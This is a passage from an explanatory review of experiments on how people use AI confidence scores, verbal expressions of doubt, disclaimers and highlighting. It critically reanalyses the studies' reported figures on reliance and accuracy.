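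A low score could also help by prompting people to check an answer elsewhere, but none of these experiments allowed for that. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studies how the level of detail in a language model's expressions of uncertainty affects such checking. It records whether participants relied on the model's response, the links provided or their own internet searches, and asks how confident they were in the model and in their final answers.

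### The meta-analysis

Individual experiments may be too small to detect a modest effect, but pooling their results can help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

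They made two main comparisons. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). They then checked whether these results differed between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and experiments that did not:

| | AI's confidence shown (101 results) | Not shown (269 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
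| Compared with the person alone | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Results are better with displayed confidence in the first row and worse in the second, but neither difference is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that confidence displays do not, on average, affect how well people and AI work together, and suggest that researchers might put less effort into studying these displays.

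The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The difference in the first row is 0.17, and its 95% confidence interval would be roughly −0.11 to 0.45 if the two averages were independent. With a standard deviation of ten percentage points between people, that interval runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of between four and five. The gains predicted for the 2024 MMLU experiment were mostly within that range.

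A more basic problem is that the analysis compares different experiments. Those that showed confidence may also have used different tasks, participants and AIs, and some of those differences matter a lot. For example, when people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

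Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

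This could account for both rows of the table. Suppose the share of results in which people outperformed the AI was 17 percentage points higher with displayed confidence than without. In the first comparison, results where people outperformed the AI differ by 1.00 from those where they didn't, so this imbalance alone would produce a difference of 0.17 in favour of showing confidence. In the second comparison, people gained less from the AI when they were the better partner (0.40 against 0.74), so the same imbalance would produce a difference of about 0.06 against showing it. The observed differences are 0.17 and 0.07. The table could therefore look almost the same even if confidence scores had no effect, though this doesn't prove that the imbalance exists.

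The comparison could also hide a real benefit if the experiments with confidence displays used less favourable tasks. The results vary greatly. In the first comparison, only about 2% of the variation comes from sampling error, while about 74% comes from differences between experiments and 24% from differences between results within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that much of this variation remains unexplained, and that they had too few studies to examine how the factors interact. They also had not committed in advance to examining confidence as a factor.

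The analysis records only whether an experiment displayed confidence, so a score that separates right answers from wrong ones very well counts the same as one that barely varies. The data also include experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which every group with AI help saw a score, so these add results to the table's column for displayed confidence but none to the other. A meta-analysis would avoid many of these problems if it pooled only differences between people in the same experiment who saw an answer with a score and those who saw it without one. It would also need newer studies, since the search ended in June 2023 and few of the AIs resembled current chatbots.

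The table below compares the designs. None tests answers to four-option questions with and without a numeric score, so the small groups in the Kapoor study provide the most direct test.

| Source | Task and AI | People | Comparison | Response to the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | Two-option income predictions, classifier | 72 in eight groups | Score or no score, two-stage | Switching followed the AI's confidence more closely | No significant difference |
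| Zhang and colleagues, second experiment | The same | 9, compared with 18 from the first | Explanation, score or prediction alone | More switching with the score, no change with the explanation | No significant difference |
| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT task | Four-option questions, RoBERTa | About 100 per condition | Answer and score, or no AI; no answer-only condition | Some reported using it (22% across all three tasks) | 20.1% relative gain over no AI; effect of the score unknown |
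| *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* | Yes-or-no questions, language models | 386 and 379 | Answer alone, or answer and stated confidence | Own confidence rose by 16 points, against 11 without the score | 69.9% with the score, 69.0% without |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Many tasks and AIs | 106 experiments | Between experiments that showed confidence and those that did not | Not analysed | No significant difference |

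## Experiments that change how trustworthy the score is, or how sure the user is

The cleanest way to test whether people use a confidence score is to change only the score. If two groups see the same question and answer, but the answer is marked 60% for one group and 80% for the other, the question is equally hard for both, so any difference in how often they agree with the answer must come from the score. In the 2024 MMLU experiment, a difference in agreement could have come from how hard the questions were.

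These experiments compare good scores with bad ones, so they can't show that a good score is better than no score unless they also include an answer-only condition. Most of the experiments below didn't have one. None of the experiments below used a language model's own scores, so they are also only indirect evidence about language models. In three, the researchers made up the scores, two used simple classifiers trained on census data, and one showed people no scores.

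### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got about 65% right on their own. They answered first, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence score, given as a percentage, and could revise. There were three groups of 42 people. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its scores averaged 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Each score was within 15 points of its group's average. Participants did ten practice photographs, filled in a survey about the AI and then did 30 more. They were never told the right answers.

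Few people noticed when the scores were wrong. In the survey, 12 of the 42 people shown scores that were too low called the AI underconfident, and 11 of the 42 shown scores that were too high called it overconfident. Guessing at random among the three possible replies would have produced about 14 correct replies in each group. Most people thought the scores were accurate, and the three groups trusted the AI about equally.

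Participants' switch rate was 40% when the scores were too low, 57% when they were accurate and 70% when they were too high. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with accurate scores, compared with 6.5 points when they were too low and 7.2 points when they were too high (p = 0.018 for each comparison with accurate scores). The following table breaks down these gains, using counts calculated from the published percentages. Each row covers 1,260 decisions, and the last three rows come from a second experiment in which people learned how well calibrated the AI was.

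| Average score | Told about calibration | Right answers gained by switching to the AI's answer | Right answers lost | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 147 | 65 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 238 | 88 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 236 | 145 | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 174 | 86 | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 241 | 83 | 12.5 points |
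| 80% (too high) | Yes | 173 | 72 | 8.0 points |

The counts assume that the paper's "disuse rate" is the share of the AI's right answers that people did not switch to, including those they had already chosen themselves. With this reading, the counts are whole numbers in all six groups. The published disuse rates of 73 to 83% are also much less alarming than they look, because people had usually picked the right answer before the AI showed it.

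Scores that were too low made people pass up right answers. Scores that were too high made them accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, which is a little odd, because an inflated score should make right answers more persuasive too. Perhaps people were already accepting nearly all the right answers they ever would. Or the scores in this group may also have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers fixed the average score in each group but don't report how well the scores made that separation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration. They also don't say outright that the AI's answer for each photograph was the same in all three groups. Still, the groups' AIs were equally accurate, so a 30-point difference in switching is hard to explain unless people were reading the scores.

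In their second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people and told them before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and how accurate they and the AI had been overall. About three quarters of those whose AI was underconfident or overconfident could now describe its scores correctly. The rest could not, even though they had confirmed reading a notice that told them.

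Warning people that the scores were too high or too low barely helped. Those warned that the scores were too high switched to the AI's answer only 46% of the time, less often than people with accurate scores. Compared with the unwarned group, they avoided 73 losses but missed 63 gains. People warned that the scores were too low had reason to follow the AI more often, but their switch rate rose only from 40% to 45%, which was not a significant change. Both warned groups also rated their trust in the AI's answers between half a point and a point lower on a seven-point scale, although the AI was as accurate as before.

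Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The wording of the notice may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that gives 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so people who took the example literally would have corrected too far. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is also weaker than those within each experiment, because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other instead of randomly assigning people between them.

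### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. The design was again two-stage and the AI was again simulated, but participants saw the AI described as highly, moderately or slightly confident instead of seeing a percentage. People in a pilot study got about 26% of the puzzles right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The AI got half of them right.

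On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted the answer and by two points where it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call these two sets calibrated and miscalibrated, but a single answer can't be either. A well-calibrated model still gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and they would count each of those as miscalibrated. Their comparison is closer to perfect versus reversed discrimination. No developer could expect an 18-point gain from recalibrating a real model, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

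The design also does not isolate the effect of the label. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label. If the puzzles with fitting labels were easier to solve once the right answer had been pointed out, accuracy would have risen more on them regardless of the labels. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend varying the order in future studies.

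They also measured which kinds of mistake people made, using indices on which 1 means that the harmful and the helpful response were equally common. Among people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the index for giving up the right answer was 0.14 when the advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence one. The high label made wrong advice more persuasive, but most of these people still kept their right answer. Among people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, the index for ending up wrong was 5.96 with a low label and 0.53 with a high one, so the low label led most of them to ignore the right advice.

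Both papers found that people follow advice more when it looks confident, and that they get fewer answers right when the confidence is misplaced. On the city photographs, scores that were too high did about as much harm as scores that were too low. On the puzzles, however, low labels seem to have done more harm than high ones, probably because most people started out wrong and had few right answers to lose.

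Fregosi and colleagues suspect that their participants sensed when a label was wrong, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label was right (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The city-photograph survey is weak evidence for this, because ratings depended much more on whether the label was high confidence (2.48 on average) or low (1.87). A slightly different mix of high and low among the right and wrong labels could therefore explain the gap.

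Fregosi and colleagues cite a contrary result from Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. The two results may be compatible. Inflated scores get people to accept more advice, which helps if the AI is much more accurate than they are and they have been rejecting too much of its advice. The AI for the city photographs was only about five points more accurate than its users, so accepting more of its advice could do little to help them.

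### How long the effect of confident errors lasts

An inaccurate score can also affect how people treat later answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Each game had 60 questions. For each question, players saw an answer from a simulated question-answering system and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and found out at once whether they had won.

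ChatGPT wrote fictional questions that looked answerable but lacked a key piece of information, so participants could judge the system's answers only by their scores. Dhuliawala and colleagues had first tried real trivia, but participants looked up the answers. In an ordinary round, the system was right 70% of the time. Its scores were between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones.

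Some groups played ten ordinary rounds, then a run of wrong answers with scores of 70 to 100%, then ordinary rounds to the end. After five such errors, players bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. Varying the number of errors gave these results:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet soon afterwards, up to question 40 | Judged correctly | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly |
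|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single confident error was too small to distinguish from chance. After five or more, players' judgement eventually improved again, but their bets stayed low until the game ended about 45 questions later. From the 19th question on, players won 207 cents on average if they had seen no confident errors, 158 cents if they had seen five, and 118 cents if they had seen nine.

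A whole game took less than seven minutes on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the caution would last until the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between bursts might soften strong reactions.

Some of the lasting caution was also reasonable. By the end of a game with five confident errors, a player would have seen about 19 answers scored 70% or more, five of them wrong. In the control group, every such answer was right. Betting the full ten cents on a high score still gave the best expected winnings, but a player who dislikes losses had good reason to bet less than before.

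Another group saw five right answers with scores of only 10 to 40%. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they won almost as little afterwards, 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 cents. The control group won 5.2 cents.

Mistrust also spread between topics. In two further groups, the questions were labelled mathematics or trivia, and the confident errors occurred in only one topic. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that topic and by 0.53 cents in the other. A user who gets a few confidently wrong answers about mathematics may therefore start to reject correct answers about history.

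### Whether feedback lets people discount bad scores

The betting game also indicates how well people can learn what a score means if they find out the right answer every time. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary rounds calibrated, but the scores were poorly calibrated in the usual sense, because every answer scored above 55% was right. The expected calibration error works out at about 0.27. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. A player who accepted every answer scored 45% or higher would have been right about 91% of the time, and the control group came close to that. With constant feedback and informative scores, poor calibration did these players little harm.

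Feedback is much less useful for detecting a small, uniform error like the one in the city-photograph experiment. Suppose that a user keeps count of how often the AI is right and compares the result with its average score. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the observed share after *n* answers has a margin of error of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 28 percentage points after ten answers and falls to ten points after about 80. People therefore could not have learned from the ten practice photographs that the scores were ten points too high. Those in the second experiment who recognised the problem probably did so because of the notice.

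Calibration matters more without feedback, because users then have no way to correct the scores, and most participants in the first city-photograph experiment believed the scores were accurate. Warning people that scores are miscalibrated is a poor substitute for fixing them, since a developer who knows that the scores are ten points too high can subtract ten before showing them. Li and colleagues also regard better calibration as the real solution.

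### Correcting the user's own confidence

Even with perfect scores, users have to weigh the AI's answer against their own, and they may misjudge how likely they are to be right. Ma and colleagues ran three studies on this problem. They used the same kind of income prediction task as Zhang and colleagues, and their AI was a simple classifier that was right on 75% of the selected cases.

The first study compared 50 people who saw the classifier's scores with 44 who did not. The scores were well calibrated. The classifier was right in six of the ten cases where its scores averaged 60%, and in nine of the ten where they averaged 90%. Seeing the scores did not significantly change people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched their own results. People who saw the scores overrelied on the classifier less but underrelied on it more, so they seem to have become warier of it in general. With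 this sample size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be six percentage points if individual accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points.

In the second study, 241 people made predictions without an AI, and Ma and colleagues tried three ways of bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. One group had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong, another could bet coins on each prediction, and a third first did 20 extra cases with feedback on whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. Giving reasons and getting feedback both worked, but betting did not. People found giving reasons tiring, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their last study.

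In that experiment, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 did not, and then all of them worked with the classifier and its scores. Those who had received feedback underrelied on the classifier less and had higher final accuracy. When they disagreed with the classifier, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did accuracy on the cases where people had first disagreed with the classifier.

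It is doubtful how much of the improvement came from better self-confidence, because people may have just become better at predicting incomes. The feedback session let them practice and showed them the right answers. People who had it were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, which was more often than the classifier, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher than their initial accuracy.

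Following the more confident side also led to some errors. People who had received feedback made fewer errors than the other group when a high score came with a right answer or a low score with a wrong one, but more errors when a low score came with a right answer or a high score with a wrong one. Such mismatches can occur even when scores are well calibrated. In the first study's selection of 20 well-calibrated scores, six were low scores on right answers and one was a high score on a wrong answer.

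He and colleagues studied how people judge their own overall performance, particularly the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate how well they did. In their experiment with logical reasoning questions, people who overrated themselves relied significantly less on the AI than others did and were more prone to underreliance. The tutorial described earlier, which explained people's mistakes to them, made their self-assessments more accurate. It also seemed to improve reliance among those who had overrated themselves, but the overall improvement in reliance and performance was not statistically significant.

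Rejecting good advice could also be part of why people overrate themselves, because they then get fewer questions right and an ordinary guess about their own score becomes an overestimate. People who underrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately than others, so accurate self-assessment was not clearly the ideal. This makes sense if the AI is more accurate than they are, since they will defer to it more. The AI showed no confidence scores, so we can't tell from this experiment how overrating oneself affects the use of a score.

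### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

These studies treat the user's confidence as separate from the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much the same group as the city-photograph study, tested whether the two are separate. In it, 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with a classifier and then alone again. In the middle round, the classifier was right 80% of the time and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%. People were right only about 64% of the time without its help.

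In every round, participants stated their confidence in their own answer before seeing any advice on that case. Their average confidence still moved closer to the classifier's in the middle round, and it stayed closer in the last round, when the classifier was no longer present. The shift was not measurably different between people who used the classifier as an adviser, people who had the more confident side's answer adopted automatically, and people who just watched the classifier decide. The shift was weaker among people who learned the right answer after every case, and by the last round they no longer differed significantly from where they had started.

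Their accuracy did not change, so the shift affected only their calibration, mostly for the worse. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the classifier, so moving towards its confidence level took them further from their real accuracy. The shift helped the 25 participants who were even more confident than the classifier.

A user who is right 64% of the time and feels 70% sure would accept an AI answer with a score of 75%. If regular exposure to scores around 80% raises their confidence to 78%, the same user would reject that answer. In the groups that used the classifier as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more of its right answers and had lower final accuracy, though the correlations were modest (0.34 and −0.22). Showing high scores could therefore make users less willing to follow the AI's answers, even if every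 score is accurate.

Li and colleagues had no group that did all 120 cases without an AI, or with an AI whose scores were hidden, which weakens the evidence that people were adjusting to the classifier in particular. Most participants started out less confident than the classifier, so anything that made them surer, such as practice, would also have brought their confidence closer to the classifier's. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some people who had been more confident than the classifier became less confident. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give lower ones in the next anyway. A stronger test would give different groups classifiers with the same answers but different average scores, and check whether people's own confidence follows the scores down as well as up.

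## Numbers compared with words, highlights and other signals of doubt

In most experiments so far, people followed an AI more readily when its confidence score was high, but they were hardly more accurate than people who saw no score. The numeric format may be the reason, since many people find probabilities hard to use, and a plain "I'm not sure" or a highlighted word might help them more. But users would still have to work out whether the particular answer is wrong, and that may be just as hard whatever form the warning takes.

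A warning can make users more cautious or more selective. Cautious users follow the model less often whether it is right or wrong. Selective users turn down more of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the gap between the two rates grows. On yes-or-no questions where the model is right half the time, as in two of the experiments below, the earlier formula for reliance sensibility gives an accuracy that depends only on that gap:

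$$\text{task accuracy} = 50\% + \frac{f_r - f_w}{2},$$

where *f*_r and *f*_w are again the rates at which people follow right and wrong answers. A warning that cuts both rates by 20 points makes people more cautious but leaves their accuracy unchanged.

### How much precision is worth

A number is more precise than a phrase, but the extra precision is worth little. Suppose that a model is right half the time, that its scores have an AUROC of 0.75, and that they follow the bell-curve model from Li and Steyvers. The interface could show the exact score, or it could sort the answers into three equal groups and write "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The last column below is for an ideal user who is right 45% of the time alone. These are calculations from the model and not experimental results:

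| What the user sees | AUROC of the signal | Ideal user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 50% |
| Answer and exact score | 0.75 | 56.9% |
| Answer and one of three phrases | 0.72 | 56.6% |

The phrases reduce a possible gain of almost seven points by only 0.3. But the user has to know that here they mean the model is right about 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, respectively.

People disagree about what number a given expression of doubt stands for. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chooses phrases to match a model's confidence using a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives the average number that people attach to each of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". These averages are useful for choosing a phrase, but an individual reader may attach a very different number to it.

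Percentages are ambiguous too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them mock-ups with confidence scores of 85% and 30%. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Someone who reads 85% as "85% of this is true" may accept the main claim and doubt a detail, when the score was meant to signal doubt about the main claim.

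In the three-phrase example, the interface picks the phrase using a score with known properties. If a model chooses its own words, they may not reflect its confidence at all. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. Experiments on wording usually avoid this problem because researchers decide when the model sounds unsure.

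### Comparing formats directly

Warren and colleagues also compared numbers with words in an experiment with 5,151 participants, who saw chatbot responses to questions about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the response came with a percentage, a confidence label, wording that conveyed confidence, another indicator of confidence or sources, or nothing. The researchers also varied whether the response was correct.

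Indicators of confidence and sources slightly affected how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In the interviews, people had said that a confident error would badly damage their trust, and one said he would probably stop using AI, but there was little sign of such a strong reaction in the experiment. Players in the betting game described earlier did remain cautious after confident errors, but they saw several in a row and lost money on them.

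Warren and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, trust, attitudes toward the chatbot and whether the information seemed sufficient. Participants did not have to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether any format made people more selective in using answers or only more cautious.

*Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared degrees of doubt expressed in words but did not test numbers. In the study, 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to better performance, trust and satisfaction than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the help was. This suggests that a moderate tone helps for reasons other than showing players which suggestions are right. The result is not evidence that players became more selective about which suggestions to accept, because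 their performance could also improve if they accepted more suggestions overall and those suggestions were useful on average.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

Without a score, users have to infer the model's confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well they do this. In the main part of the study, 80 people read MMLU questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. They estimated the probability that the answer was right, then answered the question themselves. Each person saw 40 questions from a pool of 350 for each model. The researchers chose the questions to cover the range of the models' confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

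The models' letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for both models, while people's estimates reached only 0.59 and 0.60. People also overestimated how often the models were right, and their estimates were much more poorly calibrated than the models' probabilities. A separate group who judged short trivia answers did no better, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the model. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

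In a second experiment, the model first wrote that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer, and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the model expressed more doubt, so they understood the wording. But they also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all the models, the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a low score shown beside it.

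The researchers showed each degree of doubt equally often, regardless of the model's confidence. To see what would happen if the wording matched that confidence, they kept only the estimates people made after seeing "not sure" when the model's probability was low, "somewhat sure" when it was in the middle and "sure" when it was high. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates made after ordinary explanations.

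This is a simulation, because no participant saw matched wording throughout. The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, middle and high to suit the data, although they report that other boundaries gave similar results. In the study, "I'm not sure" had little to do with whether the answer was right, so people who used a system with matched wording for weeks might learn to rely on the wording more than these participants did.

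Judging whether an answer is right is not the same as deciding whether to use it. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged the answers more selectively, but the accuracy of their own answers did not improve. In both experiments together, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Overruling about 18% of the answers at a loss of six points each costs

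$$0.18 \times 6 \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

and people did in fact end up one or two points less accurate than the models.

The questions can explain the difference between the two tasks, because few participants knew enough to find a better answer than the one they doubted. Steyvers and colleagues draw the same conclusion. This lack of knowledge would limit the benefit of a number as much as that of a phrase. The study shows that people can understand a signal of doubt and still answer no better. It doesn't show whether numbers or phrases work better, since no participant saw a number.

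### Doubt in the first person

A model's expressions of doubt may help users more if they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group worked without an AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were right.

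One of these groups saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half the answers. Another saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half the answers. The last group saw no expressions of doubt. The researchers chose at random which answers would sound doubtful, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Group | Agreement with the AI | Task accuracy |
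|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. For people without an AI, agreement means how often they reached the AI's answer on their own.

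By the formula above, an increase in accuracy of almost nine points means that the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones widened by about 18 points. So people who saw first-person doubt were, as a group, more selective than people who saw none. In an analysis they had not planned, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy improved on the questions the AI got wrong and did not fall on those it got right.

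The doubt was random, so it could not have achieved this by pointing to the wrong answers. It seems to have prompted people to think or to check. In free-text comments, 13 people said the system's uncertainty led them to search for themselves, and 11 said it led them to use the links. People in the first-person group also reported using their own internet searches for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

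A comparison of doubtful and plain answers within each group looks less favourable:

| Group and answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person doubt, doubtful answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal doubt, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal doubt, doubtful answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

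The gap between how often people followed right and wrong answers is only four to five percentage points wider for doubtful answers, and its size depends on the scale used. People already followed nearly all the right answers, so there was less room for disagreement to show. Measured in odds, first-person doubt cut the odds of following right and wrong answers equally, by about 30%. Impersonal doubt cut the odds of following right answers more than the odds of following wrong ones. On this comparison, doubt mostly made people more cautious about the answer it came with.

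The rest of the improvement appeared on answers that expressed no doubt. People who never saw the AI express doubt were right on 33.0% of the questions that it got wrong. In the first-person group, the figure was 43.6% even when the AI sounded sure. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing "I'm not sure" a few times made people warier of the AI in general. They also said they were less willing to use it in future. The impersonal group was right on 32.8% of the questions where the AI sounded sure but was wrong, so their wariness didn't extend to answers that expressed no doubt.

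General wariness was good for these participants because the AI was wrong half the time, and people who worked without it did better than people who saw its plain answers. With a model that is right 90% of the time, there are far fewer mistakes to catch. If first-person doubt made people reject 20 points more of the wrong answers and three points more of the right ones, their accuracy would rise by 8.5 points with the first model but fall by 0.7 points with the second:

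$$0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 3 = -0.7.$$

Kim and colleagues chose words over numbers partly because people often misread numerical uncertainty, but they did not test numeric scores. They found that two phrases with much the same meaning can have different effects, so "words" is too broad a category to compare with "numbers".

### Disclaimers, highlights and answers left out

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three other ways of discouraging blind acceptance. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions, each with five options, and two photographs of jars, asking them to estimate the number of beans or sweets inside. People answered each question first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question.

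A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. Another quarter saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer with a request to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, using strong red for probabilities below about 37% and pink for those between 37% and 61%. The last group got implicit answers, which either gave reasons for an option without naming it or worked through an estimate without giving the final sum.

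The table gives the results for the LSAT questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

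Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, by 14 points for highlighting and eight for implicit answers, though neither increase was significant. Highlighting therefore made people more cautious but hardly more selective. The result for implicit answers is less clear, because they reduced people's reliance on bad advice more than on good advice.

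The disclaimer reduced overreliance and, if anything, underreliance too, so it is the only one that seems to have made people more selective. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). Caution alone can also raise this ratio. If people with plain advice had followed both kinds 20 percentage points less often, it would have risen to 46/36, or 1.28, with no change in the gap between the rates. Caution alone doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because the rate for right advice didn't fall.

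The result is still surprising because the disclaimer was the same sentence every time, so, like a constant confidence score, it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it helped people reject wrong advice in particular, it must have made them read the advice more carefully, and they must have known enough to spot the errors. That is plausible for logic questions, which anyone can reason about. Bo and colleagues rejected MMLU for the experiment because its questions tend to test facts that people either know or don't.

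The evidence is also thin. It rests on two questions, and the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks, so one borderline result could easily be due to chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between plain advice and any intervention. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a fixed disclaimer after a while.

The benefit did not carry over to the jars. We call advice good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own first guess, and count people as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it. People who saw plain advice followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. With the disclaimer, both figures were six to eight points lower, so people were more cautious but no more selective. Highlighting changed little. With implicit answers, people followed good and bad advice equally often (45%), so they were less selective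 than with plain advice. Many probably did not bother to work out the missing sum.

Highlighting was also the only intervention that made people rate the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring. With highlighting, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, which made their confidence less trustworthy. Part of the trouble may be that the colours represent probabilities, and a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, as with "Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter". People who don't know this may doubt a sound argument.

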